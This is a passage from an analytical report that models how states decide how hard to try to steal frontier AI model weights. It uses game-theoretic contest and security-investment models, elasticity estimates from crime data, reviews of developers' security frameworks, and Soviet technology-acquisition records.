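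The 80% to 90% figure is also hard to convert into labour saved, because an agent may try many things that an experienced operator would skip. If AI took 90 of every 100 steps, but half of its steps were unnecessary, it would have replaced 45 of the 55 steps that mattered, or 82%. Capacity would then rise by a factor of 5.5 instead of ten, even if the whole job were tactical work. Anthropic noticed these campaigns and stopped them, whereas a state stealing weights needs to stay hidden until it has copied a very large file. The Hugging Face intrusion is better evidence that agents can break in without a human operator, but it doesn't show that a state could direct them at one company and keep them from being detected.

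AI labour is also limited. Agents need computing power, and a state that rents agents from an American developer can lose access as soon as the developer closes its accounts. The state could run open-weight models instead, but these are weaker at cyber tasks than the best closed models. Stealing a frontier model would remove that disadvantage, so the first successful theft could make the next one easier. States therefore have another reason to value a model that is good at cyber operations.

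While computing power is short, a state still has to choose where to use its AI agents. The group that resembled Midnight Blizzard used its agents against the Ukrainian government, military and diplomats. For a state at war, those targets were probably worth more than an AI developer's weights.

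## How do the developer's defences change the attacker's effort?

A state deciding where to send its teams also considers how well each target is defended. Better security makes each attempt less likely to succeed, so the state may give up, or it may try harder because a model worth billions can justify a large operation where a small one would fail. Its reaction depends on how strong the defences are compared with the model's value to the attacker, V.

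### Security spending when the threat is fixed

The best-known model of security spending leaves the attacker's reaction out. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should pay to protect a set of information. In their model, an attack comes with a fixed probability and succeeds with probability v if the company adds no security. Spending z lowers the chance of success to S(z, v), and each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If L is the loss from a theft multiplied by the chance of an attack, the company should choose the z that maximises

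[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

For two broad families of S, Gordon and Loeb found that the best amount to spend on security never exceeds 37% of the expected loss, vL. They also found that a company may do better to protect moderately vulnerable information rather than its most vulnerable information, which can cost too much to secure.

One of their families includes S = v/(1 + αz), where v is the chance that an attack succeeds without the extra spending, S is the chance with it, z is the amount spent, and α measures how well the spending works. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $2 billion, the chance of an attack is 50%, v is 20%, and α is 0.05 with z in millions of dollars. Without the spending, the expected loss is $200 million. The best amount to spend is about $43 million, which cuts the chance that an attack succeeds to 6.3%. If the loss from a theft is four times as large, the best amount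 rises to only $106 million, and the chance of success falls to 3.2%.

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a developer whose AI models become more valuable also becomes safer, even though its security budget grows more slowly than the value it protects. This holds only if attackers don't try more often or harder than before. Gordon and Loeb assume that a company cannot influence the threat, and they say they did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. A frontier AI model could be a national asset, and its theft could cause catastrophic losses.

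### When the attacker moves second

Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, add an attacker who sees the defences and then decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p. In this report's notation, the attacker's best number of attempts is

n = (1/a) ln(aV/c), where a = −ln(1 − p)

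or zero if aV is less than c. This is the formula for dividing teams among targets, with the cost of an attempt in place of the shadow price. The table applies it to a model worth $1.7 billion and a combined human and technical operation costing $100 million.

| Illustrative chance that one attempt succeeds | Attacker's best number of attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 92% |
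| 30% | 5.1 | 84% |
| 15% | 6.3 | 64% |
| 10% | 5.5 | 44% |
| 6% | 0.8 | 5% |
| 5% | 0 | 0% |

As security improves, the attacker at first makes more attempts, then fewer, and finally none. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to stop all attempts the "Price of Deterrence". In the example, the attacker stops once an attempt has less than a 5.7% chance of success. The last improvements reduce the total risk the most. Cutting the chance of success per attempt from 30% to 15% lowers the total risk by 20 percentage points, while cutting it from 10% to 6% lowers the total risk by 39.

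This explains why the defender's best policy can change abruptly. Depending on its initial vulnerability, the defender should pay the full Price of Deterrence, spend a moderate amount or spend nothing, and a small difference in that vulnerability can change which option is best. Ebel and Mitra find that the defender should generally spend more than Gordon and Loeb's model recommends, in some cases almost as much as it stands to lose.

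However, a developer may lose much less from a theft than the state gains. If a foreign intelligence service uses a stolen model in secret, the developer's customers may keep paying. A developer that considered only its profits could then rationally leave itself open to an attack that its government would pay a great deal to prevent.

To deter a state, defences must also make cheap attacks unlikely to succeed. If a $10 million operation could steal the same model, the chance of success would have to fall below 0.6% before the state gave up. A state short of skilled teams gives up sooner, because using them for the theft takes them away from other work. If the value of that work doubled the cost of the $100 million operation, the threshold would rise from 5.7% to 11%.

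The decline in attempts before the threshold is less certain than the threshold itself. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker pays for all its attempts even if an early one succeeds. A patient state could instead make one attempt at a time and stop when it had the weights. It would keep trying as long as a single attempt was worth its cost, so it would need ten attempts on average at a 10% chance of success and about 17 at 6%. Its effort would therefore rise with the developer's defences until it gave up.

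### A simple contest

The same reasoning works for the effort behind a single attempt. Let e be the attacker's effort and d the strength of the defence, both in the same units as V, and let the chance of success be

p = e/(e + d)

If the two are equal, the attacker succeeds half the time. The attacker wants to maximise Ve/(e + d) − e. Another unit of effort adds Vd/(e + d)² to the expected gain and costs one unit, so the best effort is where Vd/(e + d)² = 1. Solving for e gives

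e = √(Vd) − d

and zero once d reaches V. Putting this back into the formula for p gives

p = 1 − √(d/V)

| Illustrative value V | Defence d | Attacker's best effort e | Chance of success p | Attacker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 400 | 25 | 75 | 75% | 225 |
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 400 | 225 | 75 | 25% | 25 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The chance of a successful theft depends only on the ratio of defence to value, so a developer has to increase its defence in proportion to value to keep that chance constant. Even then, it should expect heavier attacks as value rises. In the table, quadrupling the value without changing the defence raises the chance from 50% to 75%. Quadrupling the defence as well brings it back to 50%, but the attacker now puts in four times as much effort as at the start and has four times as much to gain.

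For a given value V, the attacker's effort is highest when the defence is a quarter of V. Effort is 75 in both the second and fourth rows, although the attacker succeeds three times as often in the second. An observer therefore could not tell from a state's effort alone whether the developer's defences were weak or strong.

To hold the attacker's chance of success, p, at 5%, the defence d must be about 90% of V, or $1.53 billion for the $1.7 billion model. The developer need not spend that much, because d measures the effort needed to overcome the defence. If each dollar of security spending offset ten dollars of the attacker's effort, about $153 million would be enough.

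Even if the defence grows in proportion to the model's value, the yearly chance of theft will rise if the state also attacks more often. With p held at 5%, going from one attempt every two years to two a year would raise that chance from 2.5% to 9.5%. Keeping it at 2.5% would require cutting p to 1.25%. If the model's value has quadrupled, that takes slightly more than four times the original defence.

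In the contest, the attacker knows d, but real intelligence services often have to guess it. Anthropic (2026) removed parts of its public Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety and security goals, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections. Such secrecy may make an attack harder to plan, but a state that underestimates the defences might attack a developer it would otherwise have left alone.

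### Where diverted attackers go

A state that gives up on a well-defended target can send its teams to attack another. Suppose two rival developers have equally good models, each worth 400 to a state that needs only one of them. The first has a defence of 25 and the second a defence of 100. The state gains more by attacking the first, where it has a 75% chance of success. If the first developer raises its defence to 121, the state gains more by attacking the second, where its chance is 50%. The first developer's spending has therefore cut the total risk of theft from 75% to 50%, but raising its defence beyond 121 will not reduce that risk further unless its rival improves too.

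*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) examines how such dependence affects what defenders spend. In its "weakest-link" game, everyone's protection equals the lowest level any participant provides, so extra spending by the others achieves nothing. This fits a developer and its suppliers. If the developer's servers have a defence of 100 but a supplier with access to the weights has a defence of 25, a state will go through the supplier and succeed 75% of the time. However, the paper treats the probability of attack as given, so its games describe how defenders respond to one another and do not predict which target a state will choose next.

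A state can also switch from stealing weights to stealing algorithmic insights. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, estimates that stealing a month's most important insights requires about a million times less data transfer than stealing the weights. Restricting a data centre's connections therefore protects weights much more than insights. Dean expects the leading American developer to be able to protect its weights against top-priority state operations before it can protect its insights, which will take until 2028. If a state with strong laboratories sees weights becoming harder to steal, it has good reason to go after the insights before they also become harder to steal.

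### Is there only one good chance?

A developer that discovers a theft is likely to change its defences. In Dean's forecast, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, the US government finds out within a month, and the developer improves its security. China does not steal the weights again. In an online discussion, a commenter who had worked on the scenario gave two reasons for leaving out a second theft. The developer and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower, and China would by then be only two or three months behind, so it would gain too little to justify the extra effort. The commenter also called the choice a toss-up.

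The contest supports the argument under some conditions. If the first theft takes a model worth 400 that is protected by a defence of 25, the state's net gain is 225. If the next model is worth only 100 more than what the state already has, and the developer has raised its defence to 100, another attempt is not worth making. But if the next model is advanced enough that stealing it is again worth 400, the state should attack and will succeed half the time. A second theft is worth attempting whenever its value is still above the defence, which might be the case when progress is very fast.

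Another commenter, who had reviewed the scenario before its release, thought that China would probably have stolen at least part of a later model, because models were becoming smaller and easier to compress, and limits on data transfer would therefore help less than the scenario assumed. The argument that there would be only one theft also assumes that the theft is discovered, since a thief who stays unnoticed can copy the next model with little extra effort.

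A state that expects only one good chance to steal a model has to choose when to take it. Attacking a model worth 100 behind a defence of 25 gives a net gain of 25. If value and defence both quadruple within a year, waiting raises the net gain to 100. But if the defence rises to 256 while the value rises to 400, waiting reduces the net gain to 16, and the state should attack now. A credible public plan to improve security faster than models gain value could therefore lead states to attack sooner.

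### Security thresholds in developers' frameworks

AI developers publish frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. Between thresholds, a model's value can rise steadily while its security stays the same. In the contest, if defence stayed at 25 until value reached 400 and then jumped to 100, the chance of theft would rise from 50% to 75% before falling again.

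OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development. The second requirement matters more for theft because an unreleased model is probably worth the most to a state. A critique of the framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called on the company to say which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not, and ideally to aim to have the option of reaching SL5.

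OpenAI's models have now reached Critical, the higher of the two levels in its framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said in August that the company could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported the release of a Critical model to vetted customers in November. The framework has no higher cybersecurity level to prompt better protection as later models become more valuable. A revision could add one, and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun revising the framework. It also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing needs, so stronger controls can take resources away from research.

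Anthropic has been more explicit about which attackers its standard covers. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic judged its ASL-3 security standard by whether it highly protected the weights against "non-state attackers", so the test did not cover top state attackers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. The policy also recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing novel chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For automated research, the recommendation explicitly includes attackers backed by top-tier states.

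But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company reasons that some commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. A summary of Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company also cited RAND's view that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. Even if every developer followed the recommendation to reach SL4, they would still be vulnerable to top-priority state operations.

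The thresholds also differ from V because they depend mainly on the harm a model could do, whereas a model's value to a thief depends on its lead over the best substitute. A model that speeds up AI research without automating it could be very valuable to a rival state before it reaches Anthropic's research threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon needs strong protection even if a state already has a better model and would gain nothing by stealing this one.

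### Defending against next year's value

Security takes time to build, so a developer that starts when a model becomes valuable may finish too late. Dean estimates that moving from the third level of protection for weights to the fifth would take about 12 months, even if the government made it a top priority. Dean counts a level as reached if the defences would stop 95% of attempts by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights within two months. Security professionals whom Dean polled anonymously at workshops tended to agree that the fifth level would need government help and more than six months. These forecasts were made in April 2025 as part of a scenario, and no AI developer is publicly known to have completed such an upgrade.

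Anthropic's schedule shows how the gap could arise. In its roadmap, Anthropic says its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target for its main set of security improvements is 1 July 2027. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The forecast of a long delay may therefore be too pessimistic for some controls, though Anthropic had put less work into the matching physical security.

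Delays do the most damage to developers that start out well defended. With a value of 100 and a defence of 81, the attacker's best effort is only 9, which gives it a 10% chance of success. If the value quadruples while the developer is still building its next defences, the attacker's best effort rises elevenfold, to 99, and its chance of success rises to 55%. To hold that chance at 10%, the developer would need a defence of 324 in place by then. With a 12-month lead time, it would have to start building while the model was still worth 100.

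## What curve should link model capability to the rate of attack?

A state attacks a developer more often when it thinks the developer's models are more valuable, which depends largely on what the models can do. Linking capability to the attack rate, λ, therefore takes two curves, one from capability to the model's value to the attacker, V, and one from V to λ. These curves can have different shapes. V might jump while λ barely changes because the state's teams are already fully occupied, or V might rise slowly for years and λ jump only when officials make the developer a priority.

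### From capability to value

The simplest assumption is that each step in capability raises value by the same percentage. If V doubles every year, it reaches ten times its starting level after about 3.3 years and a hundred times after 6.6. This smooth growth is plausible as long as better models mostly speed up or lower the cost of existing work, such as translating intercepted messages or writing software.

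Value could rise much more abruptly when models take over AI research. Suppose AI does a share s of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Raising s from 40% to 50% increases the speed from 1.7 to 2 times normal, while raising s from 80% to 90% doubles the speed from 5 to 10 times normal. Even if capability improves steadily, most of the gain comes once AI does nearly all the work. The formula assumes unlimited computing power, so a state short of chips would gain much less.

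Dean makes a related argument about the American lead over China, which the AI 2027 scenario puts at about six months. The lead stays the same length in 2026 but matters more, because models have begun to speed up AI research and the advantage can compound. In the value formula, the gap g is constant while B, the yearly benefit of frontier access, jumps.

Military advantage can also be close to all or nothing. A model that finds the flaws in an enemy's air-defence network before the enemy fixes them could be worth far more than one that finds them a month too late, though the two might score similarly on a test.

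The attacker's uncertainty makes such a jump less sudden. If a state thinks a developer's next model has a 10% chance of being worth 100 times as much as the current one, and a 90% chance of being worth the same, it should value the next model at about 11 times the current one. Part of the jump in V then comes before the jump in capability. A state that hasn't noticed the possibility will react only after the model has shown what it can do.

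Formulas for λ that use the ratio V/V₀ need a scale with a meaningful zero. Most capability indices don't have one, so their scores shouldn't be put directly into these formulas in place of value. For example, if a model's index rises from 50 to 75, the ratio is 1.5. Adding 100 points to every score would leave all the rankings and gaps between models unchanged, but the ratio would fall to 1.17.

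The same progress can also look very different on different tests. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) uses two tests of hacking ability to estimate how AI changes cyberattacks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. The best scores it used, from 2025, were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Neither score measures how much a state would gain by stealing the model. Scores also can't rise once a model solves every task, even if models keep becoming more valuable.

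A benchmark also measures a model by itself, not its lead over the best substitute. Analysts can still use benchmark scores to estimate that lead in months, but they then need a separate estimate of what a month of lead is worth.

### Four ways a state could respond

The curve that economists would probably try first has constant elasticity:

λ = λ₀(V/V₀)^ε

λ₀ is the attack rate at the starting value V₀, and the elasticity ε is the percentage by which the attack rate rises when value rises by 1%. This curve fits a state that has many possible operations against a developer, each with a different cost, and carries out every one that is worth its cost. If doubling the acceptable cost doubles the number of operations available, ε is 1. If quadrupling the acceptable cost only doubles that number, ε is 0.5.

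A saturating curve has a ceiling, λmax:

λ = λmax · V/(V + V*)

V* is the value at which the attack rate reaches half its ceiling. This curve fits a state with a limited number of teams. At low values, the teams are mostly free, and the state attacks more often as it finds more operations worth doing. At high values, the teams are always busy, so raising the value further adds almost no attacks. Ecologists use the same curve for predators, which can't hunt while they are handling prey they've caught.

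A step function fits a state whose officials keep a short list of priorities. A developer gets only routine attention until its models are valuable enough to put it on the list, and then it faces several serious attempts a year. The budget that Edward Snowden leaked is consistent with such a list, since most of the American offensive cyber operations in it were against top-priority targets, but it doesn't show how targets got onto the list. The step may depend on how the developer ranks against other targets instead of on its models' value, so a developer could drop off the list because a war had made other targets more urgent.

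With no response, the attack rate λ stays at λ₀ as models become more capable. We would expect this from background attackers who would hit any similar company, from a state that has not understood what the models are worth, or from a state that is already attacking as often as it can. A flat attack rate is much less reassuring in the last case.

Two results from earlier in this report fall between these curves. If the price of a team's time is fixed, effort rises by a constant amount for each tenfold rise in value. If the defence is fixed and weak, effort rises roughly with the square root of value.

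The table compares the curves for a developer that starts with one serious attempt every two years (λ₀ = 0.5). Each attempt has a 5% chance of success throughout. The ceiling is five attempts a year, which makes V* nine times the starting value. The step to five attempts a year occurs when value reaches 30 times its starting level.

| Illustrative curve | Attempts a year at 1, 10 and 100 times the starting value | Yearly chance of theft at the start | At 10 times the value | At 100 times the value |
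|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity, ε = 1 | 0.5, 5, 50 | 2.5% | 22% | 92% |
| Constant elasticity, ε = 0.5 | 0.5, 1.6, 5 | 2.5% | 7.6% | 22% |
| Saturation at 5 attempts a year | 0.5, 2.6, 4.6 | 2.5% | 12% | 21% |
| Step to 5 attempts a year | 0.5, 0.5, 5 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 22% |
| No response | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Three of the curves give almost the same risk at 100 times the starting value, but the risk rises at different points along the way. With the saturation curve, more than half of the increase comes with the first tenfold rise in value. With the step curve, the whole increase comes after that, and a developer that waited for attacks to increase before improving its security would have very little time.

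An elasticity of 1 can't hold indefinitely as a model's value rises. Fifty attempts a year is about one a week against a single company, and another tenfold rise in value would imply 500 a year, or more than one a day. Constant elasticity is best treated as an approximation over a limited range of values, with a ceiling on the number of attempts somewhere above that range.

### How strongly do other thieves respond?

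No published estimate of ε exists for states that steal AI models, but economists have measured it for ordinary theft. Draca, Koutmeridis and Machin (2019), in *The Changing Returns to Crime*, matched monthly police records of goods stolen in London between 2002 and 2012 with the prices of those goods. Across 44 consumer goods, a 1% rise in price went with a 0.35% rise in thefts on average. For metals, whose prices depend on world markets, thefts rose by more than 1%. *Criminals' Response To Changing Crime Lucre*, a study of cargo theft, found an elasticity of 1.225 over seven months.

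These estimates are too far apart to settle much. With ε = 0.35, the developer's yearly risk would rise from 2.5% to 5.4% at ten times the value and to 12% at a hundred times. With ε = 1.225, it would rise to 34% at ten times the value and to near certainty at a hundred times, when there would be 141 attempts a year. Both calculations apply the estimates to increases in value far larger than the price changes they were based on. Thieves in London can also look up the price of copper and switch from one good to another within weeks, while an intelligence service has to guess what a model is worth and may need months to prepare.

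The theory behind the London study is more useful here than its numbers. In that model, each extra theft of a good raises the thieves' chance of being caught, and they go on stealing it until theft pays no better than honest work. With V for the price of the good, the number of thefts is

C = (V − W)/[k(V + S)]

where W is the wage from honest work, S is the punishment and k measures how quickly the risk of capture rises. Draca and colleagues use the model to show that thefts rise with price. But the formula also implies a threshold, because nobody steals when V is below W, and a ceiling of 1/k, because at that point every theft would end in capture. If W is zero, it becomes the saturating curve, with λmax = 1/k and V* = S. So a ceiling can come from the growing risk of exposure as well as from a shortage of teams, and a state that feared exposure more would need a higher value to reach half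 its ceiling.

Data on companies give another rough estimate. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) compares the number of publicly reported security incidents with the number of firms in six revenue classes, with revenue rising tenfold from each class to the next. Firms with more than $100 billion in revenue had almost 1,200 times as many incidents per firm as those with less than $10 million. These two classes are five tenfold steps apart, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6. If revenue stands in for value to an attacker, this is close to the ε = 0.5 row of the table.

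But revenue is a poor stand-in. Large firms have more employees and more systems to attack, which raises their incident count whether or not attackers prefer them. The study also counts only incidents that compromised something, so it reflects the rate of successful attacks, λp, rather than the rate of attempts, λ. In the Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), the largest firms have the greatest exposure to attack and strong defences, according to scores from a ratings company. If an attempt against the largest firms were only a tenth as likely to succeed as one against the smallest, the elasticity of attempts would be about 0.8. The exposure scores come from a model, so they are weak evidence that attackers prefer larger firms.

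There is also some evidence for a threshold. Vasek, Thornton and Moore (2014) used forum posts to identify 142 attacks that flooded Bitcoin services with traffic between May 2011 and October 2013. Only 7% of the known services suffered an attack, and these 40 victims averaged between three and four attacks each. Currency exchanges and mining pools (groups that produce bitcoins together) were among the most likely targets. Attackers apparently left most services alone and returned to a few. But services that nobody discussed on the forum would appear never to have been attacked, and knocking a website offline is much easier than stealing model weights.

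### Why the first tenfold rise says little about the next

Suppose an analyst knows that the attack rate is exactly 0.5 attempts a year at the starting value and 2.63 at ten times that value. All three of these curves pass through both points.

| Illustrative curve through both points | Attempts a year at 100 times the starting value | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity, ε = 0.72 | 13.9 | 50% |
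| Saturation at 5 attempts a year | 4.6 | 21% |
| Step that the state has already taken | 2.6 | 12% |

Even with perfect data for the first tenfold rise, forecasts for the next one differ by a factor of four, entirely because of what the analyst believes about the attacker. The elasticity of a saturating curve also depends on when the analyst estimates it. For the curve in the table, it falls from 0.9 at the start to 0.47 at ten times the starting value and 0.08 at a hundred times.

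Real data would be far less informative. Suppose the developer records three serious attempts in the year when its models reach ten times their starting value. The chance of exactly three attempts is 14% if ε is either 0.5 or 1, and 22% under saturation. That count would not distinguish the two elasticities and would favour saturation only slightly. Few developers could be sure they had noticed every attempt.

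In Cyentia Institute's data, incidents per firm rise unevenly from one revenue class to the next. The implied elasticity is about 0.4 between firms with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue and those with $10 billion to $100 billion, and about 0.9 between that class and the one above it. An analyst extrapolating from the lower step alone would have expected the largest firms to have about 2.4 times as many incidents each as the class below, but they had eight times as many.

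Information about the attacker can therefore be more useful than another year of incident counts. If a state has ten teams able to attack a frontier developer, and each operation takes a team about a year, then λ from that state can't exceed about ten attacks a year, however valuable the models become. Data from the first tenfold rise could not reveal that limit if the state was still far below it.

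### When effort rises as well

So far each attempt has had the same 5% chance of success. But a state that values a model more can also put more effort, e, into each attempt. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, treat effort as something an attacker can raise by any amount, so that the chance of damage depends on both the effort and the defence. In the same spirit, let effort have its own elasticity, η:

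e = e₀(V/V₀)^η

p = 1 − (1 − p₀)^(e/e₀)

The formula for p is the curve used earlier to divide teams among targets, rewritten so that the starting effort e₀ gives the starting chance p₀. The table compares three states whose total effort rises in proportion to value, while the developer's defences stay the same. One state puts all the extra effort into more attempts, another puts it all into stronger attempts, and the third, in the middle row, divides it evenly between the two.

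| Illustrative use of extra effort | At 10 times the value: attempts a year, chance each succeeds | Yearly chance of theft | At 100 times the value: attempts a year, chance each succeeds | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts (ε = 1, η = 0) | 5 at 5% | 22% | 50 at 5% | 92% |
| Both (ε = 0.5, η = 0.5) | 1.6 at 15% | 21% | 5 at 40% | 87% |
| Stronger attempts (ε = 0, η = 1) | 0.5 at 40% | 18% | 0.5 at 99% | 39% |

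At ten times the starting value, the three states are almost equally dangerous. While p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is small, it rises nearly in proportion to effort. The rate of successful thefts, λp, therefore depends on total effort, and the two elasticities add up. How a state divides its effort between more attempts and better ones matters only once p is high, because a state that almost always succeeds but tries once every two years will steal nothing in most years.

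An observer who only counted attempts would underestimate how much the risk grows. In the bottom row, the number of attempts stays the same, yet the yearly chance of theft rises from 2.5% to 39%. In the middle row, the count implies an ε of 0.5, as in the earlier table, but the risk at 100 times the value is 87% instead of 22%.

Recruiting insiders is one form this hidden effort could take. Dean starts by assuming that 0.5% of the employees with access to an American developer's most sensitive information are leaking it to China, roughly the rate of spying among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. Dean forecasts that the share will double to 1% in 2026 as national-security attention to AI grows, then stay roughly constant because China tries harder while the developer restricts access. Counting leaks alone would therefore miss the continued increase in China's effort.

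### Several states with different ceilings

States differ in what a stolen model would be worth to them and in how many operations they can run. With several states, numbered i, each following a saturating curve, the total attack rate is

λ = Σ λmaxᵢ · Vᵢ/(Vᵢ + V*ᵢ)

The total rate of attack can look like a gradual, steady response to the models' value even if each state responds in a single step. Suppose five states each ignore a developer until its models reach a certain value, then make one serious attempt every two years. If they start at 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 times the models' initial value, the total rises from 0.5 attempts a year at the initial value to 1.5 at 10 times that value and 2.5 at 100 times.

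The mix of attackers also changes as value rises. Suppose a leading cyber power has reached its ceiling of five attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success. Ten less capable states then begin to make one attempt a year each, with a 0.5% chance. The number of attempts triples, but the yearly chance of theft rises only from 22% to 26%. If a developer faces only the leading power, a steady number of attempts does not show that other states are uninterested, because they may be about to reach their thresholds.

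Adding the attack rates together assumes that the states act independently. If one state stole the model and published it, the others would no longer need to steal it, and their attack rates should fall. If it kept the theft secret, they would carry on as before. States that share intelligence might also divide the work, and the total rate would then be lower than the sum of their rates if each acted alone.

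### The delay between a decision and an attack

A state needs time to notice a model's value, order an operation and prepare it. If this takes a period D, today's attack rate reflects the value that the state perceived D years ago:

λ(t) = f(V(t − D))

where f is any of the curves above. In London, most of the response to a price change came within three months, according to Draca and colleagues. State operations are likely to be slower, since even a standard one may take a year.

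Suppose V doubles every year, ε is 1 and the delay is 18 months. The current attack rate is then only about 35% of the rate that today's value will eventually produce. If AI progress stopped, the attack rate would still almost triple over the next 18 months. A developer would see attacks increase even though its models were not improving, and an analyst who compared attacks with model value year by year might conclude that the two were unrelated.

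A sudden jump in value makes the problem worse. If a model became ten times as valuable in January and the state needed a year to respond, a study in December would find no response. The state might also decide not to respond to that model if it expected open-weight models to catch up within four months.

But a state that expects a better model can start preparing to steal it early. The data would then show a delay between improvement and attack only when the improvement was a surprise. Forecasts of AI progress are widely available, so a competent intelligence service can probably anticipate gradual growth fairly well. It would have more trouble predicting the abrupt advances that are worth the most to a thief.

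### Better models also make attacks cheaper

Capability can also raise λ without changing V, because attackers can use AI models too. If the state cares about value relative to the cost of an attempt, c, the curve with constant elasticity becomes

λ = λ₀[(V/V₀) × (c₀/c)]^ε

Suppose ε is really 0.5. If value rises tenfold while the cost of an attempt falls to a tenth, the ratio of value to cost rises a hundredfold and the attack rate rises tenfold, from 0.5 to 5 attempts a year. An analyst who ignored the cost would conclude that ε was 1. After the next tenfold rise in value, the analyst would expect 50 attempts a year and a 92% chance of theft. If costs had stopped falling, the correct figures would be 15.8 attempts and 55%.

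AI also raises the ceiling if it reduces the work each operation requires from a team. If it let the same teams run 56% more operations, as in the earlier example where it did 90% of the tactical work, the ceiling would rise from 5 to 7.8 attempts a year. This would hardly matter at the starting value, since the teams were mostly free. At 100 times the starting value, the yearly chance of theft would be 29% instead of 21%.

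The two effects usually depend on different models. V can rise because of a model that only the developer's staff can use, while attackers become more productive only when they have access to a model themselves. Their costs may therefore fall months after V rises, unless the state has stolen the better model or can get around its safeguards.

Murray and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to estimate this second effect. They calculate the number of attacks per year as the number of attackers times the number of attempts each one makes, then estimate how both change as AI models solve harder benchmark tasks. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, and language models simulating experts gave estimates for eight others. The estimated number of attacks generally rose with AI capability. With 2025 models, it rose most for phishing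 by amateurs and data theft by lone professionals. If that is right, cheaper attacks add more to a developer's background rate of attacks than to the number of serious attempts by states.

In the scenario closest to model theft, espionage by the most capable states, the models of 2025 appeared to reduce the number of attacks. The simulated experts attributed this to AI tools getting in the way of skilled operators, but the researchers suspect that the method also contributed, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI. The human experts disagreed far more about numbers of attackers and attempts than about chances of success, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

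Comparing AI developers with other targets could help explain a rise in attacks. If attacks have become cheaper, banks, ministries and ordinary technology companies should face more of them too. If states want AI models more, attacks should rise mainly at the few developers that have models worth stealing.

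## How have states matched espionage effort to the value of a technology before?

Outsiders have obtained files from a few older espionage programmes that show how often states tried to steal a technology and what they believed it was worth. Nobody has published a similar record for AI models, so these files offer a rough check on how strongly effort rises with value, how long the rise takes and what limits it.

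### The Soviet list of requests

The Military Industrial Commission, or VPK after its Russian initials, was a committee of the ministers who ran the main Soviet arms industries, and it also managed a programme for acquiring Western technology. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes the programme using Soviet data that the United States and its allies had obtained. The paper names no author, but Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, seems to hint in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that the CIA wrote it.

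Weapons designers in 12 ministries requested particular Western documents or equipment. The VPK compiled the requests into a list, set priorities and maximum prices, and assigned the items to the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), other Soviet agencies or allied services in Eastern Europe. It could draw on a fund of about half a billion rubles a year, or roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. The ministries evaluated what they received, and the VPK reported the results to the Communist Party's Central Committee every year.

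| Item requested | Sum the VPK set aside (rubles) |
|---|---|
| MK 46 torpedo | Over 1,250,000 |
| Research documents on American missile defence | Over 200,000 |
| Documents on the space shuttle's control system | Over 50,000 |
| Radio from a U-2 spy plane | Over 50,000 |
| Excimer laser | Over 20,000 |

The VPK was willing to pay about 60 times as much for some items as for others. But a torpedo is also harder to obtain than a document, so the maximum prices reflect difficulty as well as value.

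The Soviets' choice of companies is better evidence that their effort followed value, because it depended on the technology a company held and matched the company's size only roughly. The 1985 paper ranks the 100 largest American defence contractors by how often Soviet requests named them as a source. The six largest were all among the eight named most often. Du Pont was only 80th by the value of its contracts but tenth on the Soviet list, because the Soviets wanted its chemical technology. More than a quarter of the 100 companies did not appear in the sampled requests, and many of those were in shipping, oil or construction.

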